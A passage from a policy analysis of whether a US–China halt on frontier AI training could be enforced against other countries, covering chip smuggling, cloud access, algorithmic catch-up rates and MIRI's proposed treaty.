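Suppose Washington stopped all sales to an outsider, but Beijing secretly let Huawei send it 1% of a year's output. The outsider could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, or longer if Huawei's software used the chips inefficiently. If the United States instead broke the deal by supplying 1% of Nvidia's annual output, the outsider could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks. China's cooperation is therefore essential for enforcing a low ceiling on training compute. It matters less for a high ceiling today, but would matter more if Huawei reached Epoch's optimistic figure for 2030.

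Beijing has a reason not to defect for now, since its own developers can't use the chips it exports. American sales to China would weaken that reason, because China could then spare more of Huawei's Ascend chips for export. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for some sales in January, but shipments of each product to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but no chips had arrived. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so full deliveries would add up to 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei makes in a year.

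Defection would also be hard to reverse. If one government discovered that the other was selling chips to outsiders, it could resume its own sales or abandon the deal, but neither step would recover chips already delivered. Each power might then sell just to avoid losing customers to the other.

Washington designed most of the existing controls to hold China back, which makes this partnership awkward. Beijing would probably want easier access to chips in return for helping to enforce them.

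### How much leaks

Smugglers have moved far more chips into China than a single outsider would need. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China received 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) in violation of US controls through 2025, about a third of its computing power.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up diversion cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or unproven claims, then scaled them up on the assumption that the public learns of about a quarter of all diversion, which gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both rely partly on the same news reports, and some chips are probably counted in both. CNAS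 (2025) had estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch's 169,000.

Two companies dominate the diversion cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of machines. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspectors could account for only about 86,000.

Trade records provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may instead reflect ordinary servers or differences in how the two countries classify goods.

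Malaysia has tried to stop this trade. In an interview relayed by Fortune (2025), its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship". That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth $13 million that the shipper had declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The servers' value equals about 0.4% of the two-year gap in the trade records.

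The 2,900 H100s needed for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP are less than half a percent of Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 44% of that number, and the buyer would have to gather the chips in one place without attracting attention. Smuggling therefore undermines a low limit on training compute much more than a high one.

Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so China's cooperation could close part of the gray market. But the middlemen in Southeast Asia would remain, and they could sell to other outsiders.

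### Cutting off the cloud

A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, whereas refusing to sell chips limits only future capacity. A customer training a forbidden model would also be easy to notice, because renting H100s for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about $21 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad. Five American companies own most of the world's total, and all but Meta are major cloud providers. A joint order from Washington and Beijing would therefore apply to most of the computing power available for rent.

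American law is less developed for cloud services than for chips. Export rules traditionally apply to goods, software and technology, and renting time on a remote computer is none of these. The November rule avoids this problem by continuing to control chips after delivery, so an operator that already has them needs a license before it starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office before finalizing the rule.

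Data centers must now check whether their customers are Chinese-owned. To support a deal, governments could extend those checks to anyone who rents enough chips for a training run the deal forbids. This would affect developers that rent chips, including many startups and universities, but not Mistral, which trains on its own chips, or Sber, which American companies are already barred from serving.

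Using this power can drive customers away. The June order against Anthropic made European customers wary of American models, and a similar order against a cloud customer would probably persuade others to buy their own chips.

### The suppliers are outsiders too

A US–China deal would need some of the states it leaves out to help enforce it. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips, and all but Taiwan also have AI developers of their own or belong to a bloc that does. The United States and China could hardly ask the Dutch government to withhold ASML's machines from others while telling Mistral, which is in the same single market, what it may train.

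The United States has sometimes compelled allied companies to follow its export controls and sometimes persuaded their governments to adopt similar ones. On December 2, 2024, it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and expanded the foreign direct product rule, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025). It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new rule on chipmaking equipment because they had similar controls of their own, but it did not exempt South Korea.

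Those governments accepted lost sales because the target was China, which several of them also regard as a security threat. They would have much less reason to accept losses to restrain themselves or each other. A freeze would also lock in Europe's disadvantage in computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that all of Europe's major reported AI data centers combined seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana.

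For the next year or two, slow construction may restrain Europe more than being denied chips would. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building very large AI computing centers, but a year later construction had not begun on any of them. Over the same period, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, went from receiving its first chips to running about 100,000.

### How soon outsiders could make their own chips

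Denying a country a product gives it a reason to build substitutes. China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single state fund, according to Egan. In 2025, it ordered that half of the chips in its data centers be Chinese, Semiconductor Engineering reports. After China held back rare earths in 2010, Japan backed an Australian supplier and cut its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

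Chips are much harder to replace than metals. ASML needed about 17 years and more than €6 billion to develop its most advanced type of lithography machine. Epoch doesn't expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030. Without one, China's best factory fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does with the process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei will stay three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030, despite years of state support in the world's second-largest economy.

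No other outsider has started from a comparable position. South Korea comes closest, with memory makers, Samsung's factories and startups that design AI chips, but it depends on ASML and on American machines and software. A country that the United States cut off in 2027 would therefore be unlikely to make its own frontier chips before the mid-2030s. It could make or buy older, slower chips sooner, as China does, and a few thousand of those are enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

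If deliveries stopped completely, third countries would still have the roughly eight million H100-equivalents already on their territory. New capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so their share of the world's total would fall from 18% to about 3% in two years if the leaders kept building. But Egan cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years from now the same chips could do what would take eight times as many today.

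## Would outsiders keep advancing if the two leaders stopped?

If the two leaders stopped and outsiders kept adding computing power, the outsiders could probably catch up within about one to three years. Going well beyond the leaders' level would take longer, because American and Chinese companies now supply many of the ideas, base models and training data that outsiders use.

### The two-year estimate

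The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They argue that a US–China halt without global enforcement would also fail once the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". They don't expect this under their own proposal, because they think the two powers could persuade or stop nearly everyone else.

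The estimate's only citation is Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a set of charts tracking the best models from each country. The charts cover a period when American and Chinese companies were advancing quickly and publishing much of what they learned, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if those companies stopped.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a developer's lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the developer's current level, from its gap, which is how long the developer will take to reach today's frontier. A chart of past scores shows only the lag. The lag and the gap are equal if the developer moves as fast as the frontier did, so for a developer that is a year behind, "a couple of years" is a guess that it would move at half that speed.

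### A simple model

Training compute offers another way to estimate the forward-looking gap. Suppose a model at the frozen frontier takes R times as much compute as an outsider uses today, and better methods divide the compute needed by a factor a each year. After t years, the outsider needs R ÷ aᵗ times its present compute. It catches up when that number falls to 1, which happens after:

t = ln R ÷ ln a

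If the outsider also multiplies its own training compute by g each year, the time falls to:

t = ln R ÷ (ln a + ln g)

The table gives the results in years for R = 10.

| Yearly improvement in methods (a) | Outsider's compute stays the same | It doubles each year | It grows fivefold each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

These numbers are only an illustration. The fivefold column matches the recent growth of the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Few outsiders could sustain that growth for long.

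R may be higher than 10. Mistral Large 4 probably took around 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the largest training runs of 2025, such as Grok 4's, took perhaps 30 to 50 times as much. At R = 30 and a = 3, catching up takes 3.1 years with constant compute and 1.9 years if compute doubles annually. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so an outsider might match it with much less compute.

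An outsider's compute is also likely to grow in jumps. South Korea's planned purchase of 10,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, would cut an R of 30 to about 3 in one step, and at a = 3 closing the rest of the gap would take a year. Washington could block the sale, but outsiders could still get more compute for a run by pooling some of the chips they already have.

The outsider may also get less out of each chip. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. All the major developers got more performance from a given amount of compute than small developers, DeepSeek by a factor of 2.3 and Microsoft by a factor of 60. Being three times less efficient has the same effect as tripling R, which adds a year when a = 3.

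### How fast methods improve

The model's results depend most on *a*, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. The usual starting point is a 2024 analysis of 231 language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That makes *a* about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain shared across the industry between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year.

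Newer estimates that cover more kinds of improvement tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a factor of six. Epoch AI's evidence review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of ten once it includes the later stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI proposal. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the yearly fall in the least compute anyone had used to reach various scores on the Intelligence Index. The average fall was 60-fold by one method and 16-fold by another. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

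This "catch-up" rate fits the model better than the rate at which the frontier's own methods improve, because an outsider would be trying to repeat what others had already done. But Scher's figures probably overstate it. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests a lot of noise. A commenter pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind.

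Scher's own check has another weakness. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. But Alibaba taught the newer model partly with a larger one, and the comparison leaves out the larger model's compute. An outsider could benefit the same way only if someone else had already trained a larger model.

At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. This estimate excludes gains from better data, which may account for most of the progress.

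Values of 3 to 6 therefore look reasonable for an outsider that can still learn from the leaders, while 1.5 is a better guide to what might happen if it can't.

### Would the improvements continue?

The strongest reason to expect slower progress after a halt is that some methods help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and about 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

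Two such changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. For small training runs, they could find a total gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or no more than 1.5-fold a year. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as companies use more compute.

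If so, measured progress would slow once the leaders stopped scaling up. An outsider still catching up to the frozen frontier would lose less, because it could keep gaining from methods that are already public. But the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is more easily explained by better data.

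Developing new methods takes compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume this link in their forecasts, so a slowdown in compute also slows improvements in methods. DeepSeek has shown that a company with fewer chips can also contribute important methods, but it is a Chinese company, so a US–China deal would bind it too.

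Outsiders' progress would depend largely on whether the halt covers research. If it covered only large training runs, American and Chinese scientists could keep publishing ways to train better models with less compute, and outsiders could use them. If it also covered research, outsiders would have to find more of the improvements themselves. Even that might not preserve the deal in the long run, because *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that smaller developers eventually catch up as long as shared progress doesn't fall to zero.

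Outsiders would move past the frozen frontier more slowly than they would reach it. The leaders have been increasing their compute about fivefold a year. If their methods also improved threefold a year, their effective compute grew 15-fold a year. An outsider that doubled its compute and improved its methods 1.5-fold each year would increase its effective compute only threefold a year, so it would need about two and a half years to make as much progress as the leaders used to make in one.

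### What outsiders take from the leaders

Many national projects would stop improving, because more than half of those that disclose their methods build on an existing model. Consensus Drift counts 36 uses of a base model among these projects, some of which use several. At least 28 of those uses are of American or Chinese models, including 14 of Meta's Llama and five of Alibaba's Qwen. Mistral accounts for seven. After a halt, these projects would have to turn to Mistral or a Korean developer for a more capable base model.

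Sakana's Fugu Ultra, the Japanese system that passes work to American laboratories' models, is an extreme case. After a halt, it would keep its current abilities as long as those laboratories kept selling access, but it could improve only through better software for dividing work among the models and combining their results.

Distillation, by contrast, could speed up an outsider that trains its own models. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. It takes surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 34%.

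Outsiders could still distill the leaders' existing models during a halt on training if the leaders kept selling access to them. Distillation might become easier, since those models would no longer be improving. But outsiders would gain much less from it once their own models had caught up, and building stronger reasoning usually takes large amounts of reinforcement learning, which they would have to do themselves.

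China's experience suggests that distillation isn't essential for getting close to the frontier. According to Axios, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Yet Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that this contributed little, if anything, to Moonshot's K3, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, a Moonshot competitor, also doubts that it explains the model's performance. But Moonshot had a large team and far more compute than most developers in third countries.

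The outsiders most likely to keep advancing are those that already train models from scratch, such as Mistral, MBZUAI, Sber and the Korean teams. They also borrow data and methods from Nvidia, DeepSeek and others. A halt wouldn't take away the data and papers they already have, but they would lose future datasets and methods, so the effect on them would build up over several years.

### People and AI researchers

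A halt would also leave many of the world's best AI researchers without the work they were hired to do. The United States now attracts them. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. If their employers could no longer train frontier models, they might find a laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi more attractive.

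Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so even a few hundred moving abroad could matter. Some smaller countries already have strong research communities, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranks Switzerland and Singapore first in AI researchers per capita. But those who moved would have fewer chips for their experiments, and the US and China could both restrict what researchers took with them.

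People who know something is possible can often reproduce it quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. If the two leaders halted, outsiders would still know everything that had been shown to work.

Outsiders could also use the leaders' models to do AI research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research noticeably but not dramatically, and expected the effect to grow. An outsider could rent a frozen American model or download a Chinese one and have it write code and run experiments. If such models became good enough to do most of the research, *a* could rise even though the leading companies had stopped.

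### How long could governments still impose limits?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett describes 15 ways this could happen, from chip smuggling to lobbying by AI companies, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its proposed agreement, so the paper isn't an independent check on that agreement.

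Losing track of AI chips would be difficult to reverse, and improvements in methods would be almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget what they have learned. Each problem also makes the other worse, because better methods make smaller groups of chips dangerous, and the spread of chips gives more people enough of them to use those methods.

Barnett therefore argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A 16-H100 cluster running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed performs about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/185 of 10²⁵. The table shows how long it would take for better methods to let that cluster train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

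| Yearly improvement in methods (a) | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 12.9 |

A limit on training compute therefore gets weaker every year unless governments keep lowering it. Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well. Those research limits would be hard to enforce if researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate.

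Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60 but leaves out lower ones, which would give governments much more time. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how capable a model will be before someone trains it. Barnett sees this uncertainty as a reason to act early by requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, and steering small customers toward cloud services instead of selling them chips. The United States has done some of this, but it is also approving large chip sales to the Gulf and South Korea, where developers could use the chips to continue AI development after a halt.

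## How could the rest of the world be brought in?

The US and China could extend their deal to other countries, join a coalition that others have started, or work through an organization open to everyone. The most detailed plan for limiting AI development takes the first approach, and it gives other countries very little say. Existing coalitions and global bodies give them more say, but none has limited how developers train or publish models.

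| Initiative | Members | Main duties | Enforcement | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (2025 proposal) | The United States and China first, then any country | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; registered chips; limits on research | Inspections, denial of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | People may keep using published models but not retrain them on a large scale |
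| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; incident alerts | None reported | No common limit |
| San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains (November 2026) | Ten governments, including the United States | To protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | Each country's own laws | No reported limit |
| UN framework (called for in November 2026) | Potentially all 193 UN members | Still to be negotiated | Independent oversight, if members agree | Undecided |
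| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | 29 founding members | Cooperation on AI development, rules and standards | None known | China favors them |

### Extending a deal between the two powers

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a full treaty that the United States and China would start and other countries would then join. They want nearly every country to join because they expect a halt by the two powers alone to fail within a couple of years. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

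An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, each able to veto any decision. The council could admit other countries, and Scher and colleagues expect it to consider those with great power or special leverage over AI. Every new member would also gain a veto, which would make decisions harder. Countries outside the council could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them and change the treaty for everyone.

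The limits depend on how much compute a new model takes to train:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train it, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must disclose its training code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, the developer needs no permission.

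Countries would also have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban starts at a tenth of 10²⁵ FLOP, the lower of the two ceilings considered earlier for Europe. A developer could reach it with about $2 million of rented H100 time, so it would affect universities as well as large companies. Scher and colleagues set it low on purpose, to leave a margin for better training methods. Many of the best-known models from third countries exceed it:

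| Model | Country | Estimated training compute, as a multiple of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 5 to 20 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 6.3 |
| GigaChat 4 | Russia | 4.9 |
| Falcon 180B | UAE | 3.8 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | UAE | 3.0 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan | 2.2 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 1.7 |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 1.1 |

LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 almost certainly belongs in the table too, since it would have passed the limit after training on 4.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K2. Motif 3 is almost exactly at the limit. India's Sarvam-105B is below it but would still have needed the inspectors' permission.

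Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, because the ban applies only to new training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the models with published weights, so they would instead forbid anyone to use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an older model further. This would hardly affect hobbyists, since an $11 fine-tuning run uses less than a thousandth of the compute that requires permission.

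The draft would restrict groups that train over the internet much more. It treats chips as a single cluster if their owners have networked them to work on the same job, so Covenant AI's participants would have had to register their chips, move them to declared sites, and then get permission from both powers to train Covenant-72B.

### What would happen to countries that refused

A country that stayed out would first lose access to chips. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Its developers could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest banning that too if necessary.

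If this failed, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and finally use force. They could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data center. The draft makes force a last resort and forbids members to use it to take territory or change a government. A member that attacked would have to explain publicly what would make it stop. The council would review each attack but wouldn't have to approve it in advance.

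Under the draft, members could use force if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. But the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission has that aim. Read literally, it would let members attack a Swiss supercomputer if Switzerland stayed out of the agreement and trained another model the size of Apertus. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate would probably rule this out, but the attacking country would be the first to judge whether an attack met it.

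A treaty can't bind a country that hasn't accepted it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and international lawyers disagree about how early a country may act to prevent one. A training run would be a very hard case. The threat of force would be least credible against Russia, which has nuclear weapons and already manages with few American chips.

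Scher and colleagues borrow much of their wording from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues think that even one such failure with superintelligence could be catastrophic, which is why their penalties are harsh. A government that considers the danger smaller, or thinks that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is nowhere near superintelligence, would have little reason to accept those penalties.

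The treaty would come in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch one sequence in which the United States and China first declare some uses of AI off limits. They then notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems. Other countries start by voluntarily reporting their data centers and large models in the same format, and binding limits come later. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resemble the early steps.

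### Coalitions without one or both powers

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, but the United States and China did not. Its text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, but Google and Meta did not.

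The signers promised outside testing, alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA objects that the call has no means of enforcement. The call also allows developers to publish model weights. Mistral signed 11 days after it released Large 4, which it can shut down on its own servers but not on anyone else's.

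Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the US and China as well as Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, so an agreement there would cover many more of the countries that matter than a US–China deal would. But the G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to comply.

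The San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026, part of the American-led Pax Silica bloc for AI supply chains, includes the United States but not China. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other signers as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Some reports counted only nine governments. One of these, published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA and citing the Financial Times, omits Singapore and says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

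In the San Francisco Declaration, the US, India and eight other countries agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection, from chipmaking know-how to ports and power grids. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they also called for stricter enforcement of their own rules and proposed five working groups, including one on security. The rules concern theft, illicit transfer and control by hostile actors, so they do little about open-weight models, which are published and don't have to be stolen.

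Washington could ask Pax Silica to help enforce limits on AI, since its members Japan and South Korea control important steps in chipmaking. Beijing would probably object, because the members came together largely to protect their technology from China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle". Critics elsewhere, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, complain that it is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

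Some leaders want middle powers to organize themselves instead. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or end up "on the menu". He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can do much to restrain frontier AI. As Schwab and colleagues summarize the criticism, the EU's AI Act has faltered because of delays and politically fragile enforcement, and no international agreement can bind an American government determined to control its own AI industry. Countries without a frontier developer are also disrupted by AI but earn little from it, so their position is getting worse. Leicht considers their attempts to constrain frontier developers counterproductive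 and thinks they should focus on how people use AI.

Leicht's argument is strong when the aim is to restrain American or Chinese companies. It applies less well to a country's own developers. France, for example, doesn't need leverage over Washington to decide what Mistral may publish. Schwab and colleagues agree that middle powers acting alone can't write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but they think these countries can build the testing bodies and reporting channels that a treaty would need. These could matter in a crisis, because Chatham House, a London think tank that they cite, expects meaningful global coordination only after an AI disaster that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

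### The United Nations and China's organization

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can make binding rules.

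The United States has opposed giving the UN more power over AI. In September 2025, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The US government would have to reverse that position to support the framework, and probably to join the treaty MIRI proposes.

If the two powers agreed on limits, the Security Council could make them binding on all UN members without each country's consent, because members have already promised to carry out its decisions. It did something similar in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. Russia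 could therefore demand concessions or block it, and countries without a seat would have no vote on rules they had to follow.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and offered to host in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members are about 15% of the UN's membership. Beijing presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI's benefits with developing countries, and did not propose limits on training. A Chinese AI governance plan from the same month encourages open-source communities, so the organization is unlikely to restrict open weights. If the US and China reach a deal, though, the organization could help Beijing persuade countries that distrust Washington to accept it.

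### Why outsiders might refuse

Pakistan, which holds an elected seat on the Security Council until the end of 2026, has warned the Council about the denial of technology. Most suppliers have refused for decades to sell Pakistan nuclear equipment because it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India stayed out too, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh attacked the treaty system as "nuclear apartheid" because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

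MIRI's draft is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But their companies would keep most of the world's chips, as well as models they had already trained with far more compute than anyone else could use from then on.

Many countries have also had little say in rules written by others. Schwab and colleagues point out that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty. Five were Latin American, the rest were wealthy, and none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The two-member council in MIRI's draft would be even narrower.

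Hugging Face objects on more practical grounds that open models help people defend themselves. When closed American models refused to help it investigate the 2026 break-in, it used a Chinese open model. Supporters of limits can reply that attackers can use the same models, and that closed developers could give trusted defenders special access. But defenders in a third country would then depend on a foreign company and its government, and the June order against Anthropic showed that such access can end suddenly. A deal could meet part of the objection by leaving existing open models alone and restricting only new ones that tests show are much more useful for attack than for defense.

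### What the two powers could offer

Access to AI is the most obvious incentive. Under MIRI's draft, members could run existing models and could normally buy chips from each other. Scher and colleagues also suggest pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for their own programs. Outsiders would want some assurance that the two powers wouldn't cut them off later. The draft's commentary suggests that the two powers could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if a member withdrew. Scher and colleagues suggest this to discourage withdrawal, but it would also help reassure outsiders, because the host countries would gain leverage over both powers.

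The United States and China could also offer security guarantees to countries that join. Scher and colleagues list security among the benefits of joining but don't spell out a guarantee. They do suggest that the two powers promise each other not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. That promise could be extended to every country that joined. Governments would have reason to doubt it, though, because Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain.

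Countries might also accept limits more readily if they knew when the limits would end. MIRI's draft has no end date, although Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions after researchers had shown for years that they could make AI systems safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period instead. Members would set up an organization at the start, which would specify the conditions for developing AI safely when the period ended. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke examined contains criteria for ending it completely, so negotiators would have little to copy. However, companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the time preparing to race ahead.

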